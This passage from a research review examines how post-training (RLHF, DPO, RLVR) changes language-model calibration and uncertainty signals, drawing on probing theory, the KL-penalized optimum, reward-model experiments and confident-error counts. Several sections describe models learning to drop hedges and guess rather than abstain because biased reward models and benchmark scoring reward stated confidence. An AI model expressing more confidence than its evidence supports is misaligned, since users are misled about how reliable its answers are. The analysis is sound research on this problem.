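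Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right. Without the hidden states, a probe does best by predicting 60% every time, for an average loss of 0.673. If the best linear probe on the hidden states lowers the loss to 0.45, they contain about 0.22 units of linearly usable information. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information. If V contains linear predictions of a numerical Y with fixed Gaussian noise, it gives the share of variance explained, multiplied by the variance of Y. So when Miao and Ungar report that linear probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy, they are in effect reporting usable information.

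The measure handles rescaling correctly. If post-training triples a score inside the network, a new linear probe with one-third the weight on that score works equally well. A new probe also works equally well if post-training rotates the whole space of hidden states, although a probe fitted to the base model might then fail on the post-trained model.

Usable information can also disappear while Shannon information stays the same. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state are each +1 or −1 at random, and the answer is right whenever they match. A linear probe can't do better than chance, since no weighted sum of the two numbers helps, but a small neural network can multiply them and predict perfectly. If the base model computed that product in one of its layers and the post-trained model doesn't, a researcher will find erasure with linear probes but not with small networks. *Bridging Functional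 and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a strongly nonlinear encoding has high total information but little usable information.

Computation can also create usable information, as decryption does. The layers of a language model do this when they turn the words of a question into a state from which a linear probe can predict whether the model will answer correctly. Post-training could make the later layers create less of this information. Erasure in this sense is a matter of degree, and one can measure it by comparing the usable information at the best layer of each model. For example, the post-trained model might have 80% as much information usable by a linear probe as the base model.

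### How powerful should the probe be?

The answer depends on V, and researchers disagree about how to choose it. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe, whatever its size, because it gives the tightest estimate of mutual information. This is bad advice for studying erasure, because a large enough probe with enough labels could recover the question from the hidden state and learn from the labels which questions are hard. It would find a signal even in the network with random weights.

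Information in a layer affects the output only if later layers can use it. The argument for simple probes, such as linear probes or small networks, is that later layers are also limited in what they can extract, so these probes roughly approximate them. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that simple probes may reveal whether information has a structure that later stages can exploit. The approximation is rough because an early layer has dozens of layers after it, which together can compute far more than a linear probe.

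The method in *Conditional probing* can help separate a model-specific signal from question difficulty, because it measures what the hidden state adds to a baseline W:

usable information beyond W = H_V(Y | W) − H_V(Y | W, X)

W could be an estimate of the question's difficulty, or the hidden states of an unrelated model given the same question. If the quantity is well above zero for the base model and zero after post-training, that family of probes can no longer detect the model-specific part of the signal.

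### When the model has learned the answer

Higher confidence is sometimes justified. A base model may give "Jefferson" a probability of 60%, and the post-trained model 99%, because the post-training examples repeated the fact. In that case, the uncertainty is gone because the model learned the fact better. This can't explain GPT-4's plot, since the model's accuracy hardly changed, but it matters for models that become more accurate in post-training.

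A test for erasure must measure whether each model's hidden states predict the correctness of that model's own answers. If a researcher reuses the base model's list of right and wrong answers, a post-trained model that has corrected some of the base model's mistakes will seem to have lost part of its signal.

Even with the right labels, a more accurate model leaves less to predict. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. The loss without hidden states, which is also the upper limit on usable information, falls from 0.673 to 0.325. If the measured information falls from 0.22 to 0.15, it has dropped by about a third but risen from 33% to 46% of the maximum. Comparing only questions on which both models give the same answer partly avoids this problem, but it leaves out the questions where training had the most effect.

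### When the signal takes more labels to read

Suppose 200 graded answers are enough to fit a good probe to the base model, but 20,000 are needed to fit an equally good one to the post-trained model. Under Xu's definition the signal is unchanged, because it limits the form of the probe but not the amount of data used to fit it. A researcher with 200 graded answers would still find a signal in the base model and little or none in the post-trained model.

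*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that comparing two representations at a single sample size can be misleading, because which one looks better can depend on the number of examples. Suppose each example has 100 bits, and its label depends on whether an odd number of bits in some secret subset are on. One representation is the label with, say, a 10% chance of error, so a probe is right 90% of the time from the start and never improves. The other is the 100 raw bits. These are useless with few examples, but slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough to solve for the secret subset, and the probe is then always right.

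Whitney's team recommend plotting the probe's loss against the number of labels. They also define the ε sample complexity, the number of labels a probe needs to bring its expected loss down to a chosen level ε. In the example above, this number rises a hundredfold. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) combines accuracy and effort by measuring the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who has only the hidden states. In one version, the sender refits the probe as more labels arrive, so a signal that takes long to learn makes the message longer. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information itself as what a learner can get from the hidden states after a given number of examples.

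Small samples also make the estimates noisy. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of measured usable information. For typical families of probes, the bound shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many labels. A probe's failure on a few hundred answers is therefore weak evidence of erasure. The signal in this example is usable for a developer who can grade 20,000 answers automatically but effectively unusable for someone with only 200.

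## Why preference training raises confidence

Preference training doesn't reward calibrated probabilities. Even with a perfect reward and a perfect optimizer, RLHF would make a calibrated model overconfident. In the simplest case, the model still ranks answers in the same order of confidence, so RLHF comes close to just rescaling the uncertainty signal. Biased rewards and some features of DPO can damage the signal more.

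### The best model under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, RLHF maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty, with r, β and π_ref as before:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The terms in square brackets are positive but don't add up to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

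π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective is

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. Physicists know π* as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered what control theorists had published in the 2000s.

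Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes Z:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference / β)

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*). This scale varies widely between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them on one benchmark and found that the average gap between preferred and rejected answers ranged from 0.005 to 20.2. The examples below use β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1.

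### Rewarding answers for being right

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a calibrated SFT model gives one of them a probability of 60%. On questions like this one, the more likely answer is right 60% of the time. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The model can't tell these questions apart, so it can only respond to the average reward, which is 0.6 for the more likely answer and 0.4 for the other.

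The odds before training are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Training multiplies them by exp(0.2/0.1) = 7.4, which gives odds of 11.1, or a probability of 0.917. If the model had started at 70%, the reward difference would be 0.4, so training would multiply the odds by exp(0.4/0.1) = 54.6 and raise the probability to 0.992.

The answers are still right only 60% and 70% of the time, so the model is now badly calibrated. But the answer that had the higher probability before training still has the higher probability afterward. This is true for any two questions of this kind, because if p is the old probability, the new log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)) + (2p − 1)/β, which always increase with p. A temperature of 5.8 restores 60% and 70% almost exactly, although it turns an original 90% into 85%.

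This is a quantitative version of Christiano's argument. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximizing expected reward pushes the model toward certainty, and the KL penalty only resists that push. Near-certainty therefore requires a substantial reward gap. An inequality in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) implies that raising an answer's probability from 40% to 99% requires a gap of about 5β, or 0.5 in these examples.

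The calculation must average the reward before taking the exponential. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a model that has only one possible action, after which a fair coin decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. The model can't influence the coin, but applying the formula to the action and the coin together would incorrectly put the chance of winning above 50%. Taking the exponential first would make the same mistake here, moving the 60% answer to 69% instead of 92%.

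### Rewarding confident wording

Now suppose that the reward also includes a bonus of 0.3 for any reply without hedges, whether or not the model has good grounds for confidence. The SFT model hedges 80% of the time when it is unsure and 20% when it is sure. With β = 0.1, the bonus divides the odds of hedging by exp(3), or about 20, in both cases.

| | Hedges when unsure | Hedges when sure | Odds ratio |
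|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 20% | 16 |
| After training | 17% | 1% | 16 |

The odds ratio doesn't change, so the probability of hedging still separates the two cases as clearly as before, but a single reply is much less informative. If the model is unsure half the time, the chance that it is sure when it gives a plain reply falls from 80% before training to 54% after. The mutual information between the wording of one reply and the model's state drops from 0.28 bits to 0.06.

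Repeated sampling makes the model's uncertainty easier to detect. In ten replies to the same question, at least one hedge appears 84% of the time when the model is unsure and 12% of the time when it is sure. So the same training can make a model look uniformly confident to a user who reads one answer, while a researcher with access to its probabilities finds the signal intact. This depends on the bonus being the same whether the model is sure or unsure. If the reward model penalized hedging more heavily when the model was unsure, the odds ratio would shrink.

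### Do reward models favor confidence?

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether existing reward models give a bonus for stated confidence. They took pairs of preferred and rejected answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. The scores were random integers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence. A system prompt explained the scale.

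When two versions of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the higher score, even if the answer was the rejected one in its original pair. When the preferred answers had low scores and the rejected ones had high scores, the reward models ranked the rejected answer first much more often than they did without scores. The implicit reward of a model trained with DPO showed the same bias. The bias was weaker when the team left out the system prompt.

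To see whether this affects training, Leng's team fine-tuned a reward model to favor high scores on preferred answers and low scores on rejected ones. They then ran PPO with the original and the corrected reward model on the same prompts, a quarter of the single-turn ones asking for a confidence score. They also ran ordinary PPO, without any such requests. These are the results for the stated confidence of Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first:

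| Model | CommonsenseQA: ECE | CommonsenseQA: AUROC | SciQ: ECE | SciQ: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.208 | 0.589 | 0.093 | 0.607 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 0.068 | 0.651 |
| PPO with confidence requests, original reward model | 0.222 | 0.511 | 0.096 | 0.505 |
| PPO with confidence requests, corrected reward model | 0.121 | 0.557 | 0.027 | 0.612 |

The last two rows differ only in the reward model, so the comparison is good evidence that the bias causes overconfidence. The bias also made expressed confidence almost useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUROC close to 0.5 on both datasets. This roughly matches the hedging example with a large bonus, where almost every reply expresses high confidence even when the answer is doubtful.

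Leng and colleagues summarize ordinary PPO as degrading calibration relative to SFT, but for Llama 3 8B, PPO had a lower ECE than SFT in nine of twelve comparisons across datasets and prompting styles. Accuracy rose in all nine, which lowers an overconfident model's ECE even if its confidence stays the same. The bias seems to harm calibration most when the replies in training contain confidence scores.

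Fein's team tested hedges in words rather than numbers, comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions. A reward model should prefer a hedged correct answer to an unhedged wrong one, but hedging the correct answer reduced how often the reward models chose it by 22.6 percentage points on average (range 9.4 to 30.6). The models also preferred the unhedged version of a wrong answer in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, although hedging should be an advantage when the answer is wrong. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models with the strongest bias against hedging, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

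Reward models can judge answers well without this bias. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the models' hidden states that separated hedged from direct answers, and removed it. The average penalty for hedging nearly vanished in four of the five models and became a small preference for hedging in the fifth. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

The source of the bias is less certain. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which reward models scored plain statements higher than statements with an emphatic "I'm certain", and gave hedged statements negative scores. According to the review, these scores suggest that human preference data is biased against uncertainty. But the hedged answers in the data may have been worse on average, and the reward models may have learned to use the wording as a shortcut for judging quality. Either cause would produce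 a similar bonus for unhedged answers.

Even a strongly biased reward model doesn't always make the trained model more confident. Lamparth and colleagues used the same Skywork model to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct for 600 steps with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to each prompt. Average stated confidence on trivia questions went from 0.81 to 0.80, and ECE went from 0.26 to 0.25. The starting model had already gone through post-training, so it may have had little room to become more confident. The training prompts were also general instructions, so few replies would have contained a confidence score for the reward model to reward.

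### Imperfect training and imperfect rewards

Real training rarely reaches π*. The last form of the objective shows that a model π falls short of the maximum by β KL(π ‖ π*). *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) derives the same expression for any model that falls short of the optimum. In the example where an answer should rise from 60% to 92%, a model that stops at 80% already has 82% of the possible gain. Its objective is only 0.007 below the maximum, on a scale where the reward runs from 0 to 1, so training could easily end there. A network also uses the same weights for every prompt, so it can't adjust each answer separately as the derivation assumes. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

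Unlike a fixed bonus for confident wording, errors in the reward model can change how answers rank by probability. The formula still holds, but for the reward the model receives rather than the one developers intended. Suppose the SFT model gives the right answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 40%, and the reward model mistakenly scores the wrong one 0.3 higher. With β = 0.1, the wrong answer's probability rises to 93%. It now ranks above the answer from the earlier example that reached 92% and is right 60% of the time.

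The more strongly training optimizes a flawed reward, the more the reward's errors matter. Researchers call this reward over-optimization. More preference data helps, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested the exponential formula by reweighting sampled answers and found that the best achievable gain in the gold-standard reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons.

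Changing a reward to fix a problem unrelated to confidence can also worsen calibration. Lamparth's team repeated their experiment with a penalty for long replies. At the penalty's strongest setting, ECE for stated confidence rose to 0.41. Most of the new overconfidence came from lost accuracy, which fell from 56% to 41% on the trivia questions, while stated confidence rose only from 0.80 to 0.84. AUROC also fell, from 0.72 to 0.65.

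### Preference collapse and one-sided pairs

Xiao and colleagues attribute poor calibration to preference collapse, in which a model favors one answer more strongly than people do. For example, if 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a model shows preference collapse when it gives A more than 70% of the two answers' combined probability.

The formula makes this almost unavoidable at typical values of β. Under the usual assumption about labelers, a 70% preference for A over B corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800. If the SFT model gave A and B equal probability, A ends up at 99.98%, and it would match the labelers' 70% only at β = 1. DPO has the same optimum.

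Xiao's team also argue that the collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model comes to strongly prefer one letter whether or not it is correct. This is an empirical claim about generalization, since the mathematics doesn't require a preference between two essays to affect a choice among the letters A to D. Even if the collapse does carry over, it doesn't imply that the model's uncertainty signals are erased. If the model collapses onto the option it already favored, it will be overconfident in many wrong answers, but it may still be more confident in the answers that are more likely to be right. Xiao and colleagues use further fine-tuning on questions with known answers to reduce the overconfidence.

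In the 70/30 example, DPO's loss has its minimum at a finite point because the labels disagree. Often they don't, for instance when a pair appears only once in the data. Let Δ be the margin, meaning how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. With one-sided labels, the slope of the loss is

dL/dΔ = −β σ(−βΔ)

This slope is negative at every finite margin, so increasing the margin always lowers the loss. Huang and colleagues prove this and conclude that DPO drives models toward extreme confidence on facts they don't know. But the slope flattens quickly. At βΔ = 5 it is about one seventy-fifth as steep as at zero, so how far the margin grows depends on the length of training.

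The proof covers only the margin between the two answers in the pair. Huang's team argue that a model without the relevant knowledge will widen this margin by scaling up its final logits, which would raise its confidence in general. But a model could also widen it by lowering the probability of the rejected answer and leaving the rest of its distribution nearly unchanged.

Their experiments partly support the argument. They trained Mistral 7B with DPO for ten passes through the data and measured the gap between its two highest logits. They also ran a version of DPO that stops rewarding increases in the margin beyond a limit, which is lower when the SFT model is more uncertain.

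| Training | Logit gap | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1 epoch | 3.61 | 0.282 | 47.6% |
| DPO, 10 epochs | 4.51 | 0.410 | 42.9% |
| Limited DPO, 1 epoch | 3.60 | 0.279 | 47.6% |
| Limited DPO, 10 epochs | 3.77 | 0.363 | 47.6% |

The limit prevented most of the growth in the logit gap and all of the loss in accuracy. But ECE still rose by 0.084, about two thirds of the increase under standard DPO, so the growing gap can't be the whole cause. On Qwen3 8B, standard DPO produced no runaway growth. One-sided pairs probably matter more in long training runs than in a single pass.

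### The incentive to guess

Models can also become more confident by learning not to say "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". WildBench gave partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an abstention below a fair answer with some invented facts.

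Benchmarks that give no credit for wrong answers or abstentions affect a model indirectly, when developers choose data, methods and checkpoints that improve the scores. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies the same rule directly, through the training reward.

The formula for the optimum shows how this affects abstentions. Suppose a model says "I don't know" 80% of the time on two kinds of questions, and its best guess has a 5% chance of being right on one kind and a 30% chance on the other. With a reward of 1 for right answers and β = 0.1, the trained model abstains 71% of the time on the harder questions but only 17% of the time on the easier ones. It guesses more often on both, but its abstention rate now depends on its chance of being right, which it didn't before training. A fixed bonus for confident wording would have reduced both rates equally.

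Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. An abstention scores zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer with probability p of being right is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p, the probability of being correct, is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. Apart from a change of scale, this rule is the same as giving t points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer.

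*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests the second form by rewarding "I don't know" during RLVR. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The incentive to guess therefore comes from the scoring rule, not from reinforcement learning itself. But even the improved rule encourages a model to reveal only whether its confidence is above or below t.

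### Which causes are specific to preference training?

| Cause | RLHF | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability shifts to the answer with the highest average reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confident wording earns a bonus | Yes, if the reward model is biased | Yes, if the preference pairs are biased | Usually not |
| One-sided pairs favor ever larger margins | Only while fitting the reward model | Yes | No |
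| Abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer | Depends on the labelers | Depends on the labelers | Yes, unless developers change the reward |

Sharpening doesn't require preferences, since the example with rewards of 1 and 0 applies to both RLVR and an ideal version of RLHF. Some overconfidence may not come from the rewards. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

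The bonus for confident wording is the cause most closely tied to preference training. When the automatic check in RLVR scores only the final answer, "42" and "I'm not sure, but probably 42" earn the same reward. Under the formula, RLVR should therefore make a model more certain about which answer to give without changing how often it hedges. Preference training can remove the hedges without changing the answer.

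## Output probabilities and agreement between samples after post-training

Post-training makes token confidence much less calibrated, but it seems to keep most of its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Agreement between samples can lose more of this ability, because some post-trained models give the same answer almost every time. Rescaling probably explains much of the lost calibration, since fitting a single temperature usually removes most of the calibration error.

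### Confident errors in five model families

Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people, places and works. Each model chose its most likely next token at every step. The team measured token confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and called an error confident if this mean was at least 95%. For example, Mistral 7B answered with 99.2% confidence that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*.

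| Model | Confident errors: base | Confident errors: post-trained | ECE: base | ECE: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Two annotators checked 500 of them and confirmed that 98.6% were factual errors, so faulty grading can't explain the increase.

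The size of the increase is uncertain because the paper's tables disagree. Qwen3 8B has 35 times as many confident errors after post-training in the main table, but only 10 times as many in another. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B falls from 55.3% to 45.6% in the main table, but rises on both PopQA and TriviaQA in a breakdown by dataset. This accuracy discrepancy also affects how to interpret ECE. If the main table is right and Llama was overconfident at every confidence level, about 0.10 of its ECE of 0.262 comes from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence.

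Counting errors above a fixed threshold also can't distinguish lost calibration from lost discrimination. If post-training had raised every score without changing the order, more right answers and more wrong ones would have crossed the 95% line. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of right answers above the line did rise, from 11% to 49%, as did the share of wrong answers, from 0.4% to 4.9%.

These shares allow a rough estimate of AUROC. Suppose some increasing transformation of the scores gives right and wrong answers normal distributions with equal variance. Then

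AUROC = Φ( [Φ⁻¹(share of right answers above the line) − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers above it)] / √2 )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The counts in the main table give the following values:

| Model | Right among answers at 95% or more: base | Same, post-trained | Estimated AUROC: base | Same, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 75% | 0.86 | 0.79 |
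| Qwen3 8B | 97% | 74% | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 97% | 89% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 77% | 0.88 | 0.85 |

By this estimate, discrimination fell in three models and rose slightly in two, while ECE grew by a factor of 4 to 16. The estimate relies on one threshold per model and an untested assumption about the distributions. Using the per-dataset counts instead would put every AUROC above 0.9, both before and after post-training, so the exact values mean little. But neither set of counts suggests that token confidence stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

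### How much of the increase comes from the chat format?

Post-trained models, unlike base models, normally receive questions inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. To test whether the template causes the overconfidence, Huang and colleagues also gave three post-trained models the questions without it. The table shows the number of confident errors.

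| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, no template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

All three post-trained models still made at least four times as many confident errors as their base versions. Huang's team conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their numbers don't support this for every model. Without the template, about half of the increase remained in Mistral 7B, a third in Qwen3 8B and only 15% in Llama 3 8B.

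The control may understate how much of the increase comes from the weights. The paper describes the prompts as identical, but the base models' prompt included an instruction and two worked examples ("Who wrote the novel 1984?" and "What is the capital of France?"), while the prompt for the post-trained models without a template contained only the question. Without examples, a model may divide its probability among more phrasings, which would lower its token confidence. Either way, the format matters enough that a comparison of a base model and an assistant should include both prompts.

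### Which training stage raises confidence?

Huang and colleagues repeated the test on the four public checkpoints of Tülu 3, whose answers were about three tokens long at every stage:

| Stage | Confident errors | Right among answers at 95% or more | Entropy of the first token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Llama 3.1 8B) | 63 | 96% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 258 | 92% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 88% | 2.15 |
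| RLVR | 852 | 87% | 1.94 |

Every stage made the model more confident. SFT produced the largest relative increase in confident errors, and DPO produced the largest absolute increase. RLVR added another 231 confident errors, although it uses no preferences. This fits the earlier calculation, in which rewarding correct answers was enough to sharpen the probabilities.

Several teams have studied a second sequence, which runs from Mistral 7B through SFT to Zephyr, a chat model trained with DPO. The number of confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. Huang's team attributes the drop to the form of the answers. The SFT model replied in sentences of about 11 tokens, and ordinary words such as "the" and "official" lowered its average probability below 95%. At a threshold of 80%, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against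 1,341).

They also report that first-token entropy, which they treat as a measure that doesn't depend on answer length, fell from 3.15 to 1.98 and then to 0.70. It's a weaker measure for Zephyr than for Tülu 3. Zephyr's answers averaged 29 to 41 tokens, so the first token was probably often the start of a sentence and not part of the answer itself.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, avoided this problem by averaging the entropy over all the tokens in each answer. For 200 TruthfulQA questions, the average was 1.175 nats in the base model, 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, so DPO caused about 70% of the fall. The final model still had about two thirds of the base model's entropy, but these averages don't show whether its entropy was higher on wrong answers.

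Nakkiran and colleagues measured the calibration of sample agreement on closely related checkpoints. The base and SFT models were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated. This difference is consistent with their theory, which covers only training with the cross-entropy loss, which is used in SFT but not in DPO.

One possible reason SFT quadrupled the number of confident errors in Tülu 3 is that token confidence covers only one phrasing. If SFT teaches the model to always write "Jefferson" and never "It was Thomas Jefferson", the token confidence of "Jefferson" rises even if the model is no more likely to give that answer, while sample agreement doesn't change. Another possible reason is that the theory guarantees calibration only on data like the training data, and SFT examples may look quite different from trivia questions.

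Post-training doesn't always make models overconfident, even when confidence is measured by agreement between samples. In Nakkiran's experiments, post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder math problems in OpenMathInstruct-2.

### When every sample agrees

Sample agreement can't distinguish between questions when the samples for each one all agree. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, whether the answers are right or wrong, so its AUROC among them is exactly 0.5. Token confidence may still distinguish them, because the probabilities behind the samples can differ.

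Unanimity can also be informative. If samples are unanimous on 90% of the questions a model gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, semantic entropy has an AUROC of about 0.65 over all questions, even if it ranks the rest at random. The damage from unanimity therefore depends on how many questions get unanimous samples, and on whether this happens as often when the model is wrong as when it is right.

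Liu had several models answer 200 TruthfulQA questions ten times each at a temperature of 1. Liu grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters, then counted the questions for which all ten of a model's answers fell into one group.

| Model | Unanimous questions | Average number of groups in ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 28.5% | 3.58 |
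| Llama 3.2 3B, post-trained | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Zephyr sequence: base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Zephyr sequence: SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr sequence: DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3 sequence: base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tülu 3 sequence: SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tülu 3 sequence: DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The post-trained Qwen model often repeated itself, but the finished Tülu 3 model was almost as varied as its base model. So post-training, and DPO in particular, doesn't always cause diversity to collapse. Liu attributes the difference to training recipes, though the models also differ in size and pretraining.

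The data don't support Liu's claim that DPO is the main cause of the collapse. In the Zephyr sequence, the number of unanimous questions out of 200 rose from zero in the base model to three after SFT and eight after DPO, and SFT reduced the average number of groups by as much as DPO did. The change in Qwen was much larger, but nobody can tell which stage caused it because the developers haven't released an SFT-only checkpoint.

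The share of questions with unanimous answers also depends heavily on the token limit and the method of comparing answers. Liu limited most answers to 40 tokens. In a test on 50 questions, raising the limit to 100 tokens reduced the unanimous share from 32% to 10%, and raising it to 200 reduced the share to 8%. On all 790 TruthfulQA questions, 40% were unanimous when Liu compared pairs of characters, and 79% were when Liu compared embeddings (vectors that represent meaning). On a subset of 200 questions, models that check whether two answers imply each other classified only 6% to 9% as unanimous.

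In a further test on 50 questions, one embedding model classified 78% as unanimous and another classified 92%, but their counts of groups per question were almost uncorrelated (0.033). Liu regards this as independent confirmation that answers are uniform. It could also mean that the embeddings don't reliably identify which questions have uniform answers.

### Does token confidence still rank answers?

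On all TruthfulQA questions, Liu found an AUROC of 0.599 (95% CI 0.559 to 0.637) for average token entropy and 0.548 (95% CI 0.510 to 0.589) for semantic entropy. On the 40% of questions where all samples agreed, token entropy scored 0.603 and semantic entropy necessarily scored 0.5. P(True) scored 0.427, worse than guessing, because the model labeled 89.7% of its own answers true.

Token entropy did better on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.706, or 0.724 for the highest entropy at any token. But answer length scored 0.849, and adding entropy to length improved the prediction by only 0.002, so entropy may have reflected how long and difficult the problems were.

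An AUROC of 0.6 is only a little better than guessing, so these results show that some signal remains but not that it's very useful. TruthfulQA is also an unusually hard test, since its questions target popular misconceptions that a model may have learned with confidence. More importantly, Liu gives no AUROC for any base model, so we can't tell how much of the signal was lost in post-training. The base version of Qwen3 14B might have scored 0.6 as well, which would mean no loss, or 0.8, which would mean a severe one.

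There are other reasons for caution. Liu is an independent researcher and the paper's only author, and all the main experiments used models compressed to 4 bits per weight. A model with 3 billion parameters graded the TruthfulQA answers, and its agreement with the benchmark's reference answers was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.487, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). These grades affect the AUROCs but not the counts of unanimous questions.

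Huang and colleagues compare base and post-trained models and report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.51. If both figures describe the same questions, sample agreement lost nearly all of its ability to separate correct from incorrect answers. But the paper has no table for the 0.78 and doesn't specify the questions behind either number. The 0.51 closely resembles its results for sample agreement among answers with at least 95% token confidence, a subset that is harder for any signal because it excludes the easy cases. If the 0.51 comes from that subset, comparing it with a base model's AUROC over all questions wouldn't be fair.

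Within that group of highly confident answers, Huang's team compared several signals on 500 right and 500 wrong answers per model:

| Signal | AUROC, Mistral 7B | AUROC, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Token confidence | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Entropy of the output distribution | 0.686 | 0.732 |

This supports Liu's main claim with different models and questions. Even among answers that all look nearly certain, the remaining differences in probability somewhat predict which are wrong. The practical benefit is limited. Discarding the least confident fifth of these answers raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% in Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% in Qwen.

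Huang's team also found a sign that DPO damages the ranking itself. Among answers above 95%, it lowered the AUROC of token confidence from 0.612 to 0.564 and that of output entropy from 0.686 to 0.615. Some of the drop could come from comparing the two models on different sets of answers, since DPO pushes more answers above 95%. Still, rescaling alone is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

### What temperature scaling can repair

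Temperature scaling is the standard way to correct overconfidence after training. An engineer chooses the temperature τ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on a set of questions with known answers and divides the model's logits by it. The largest logit stays the largest, so the model's choices and accuracy don't change.

In a two-choice question, the model's confidence in its chosen option is σ((z₁ − z₂)/τ), where z₁ is the larger logit, z₂ is the smaller, and τ is the temperature. At any positive τ, confidence increases with the gap between the logits, so changing the temperature doesn't reorder two-choice questions and AUROC stays the same. For example, if the gap is 4 on one question and 2 on another, the model's confidence is 98% and 88% at τ = 1, and 73% and 62% at τ = 4. With three or more options, changing the temperature can reorder questions, as in the earlier example of tripled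 logits.

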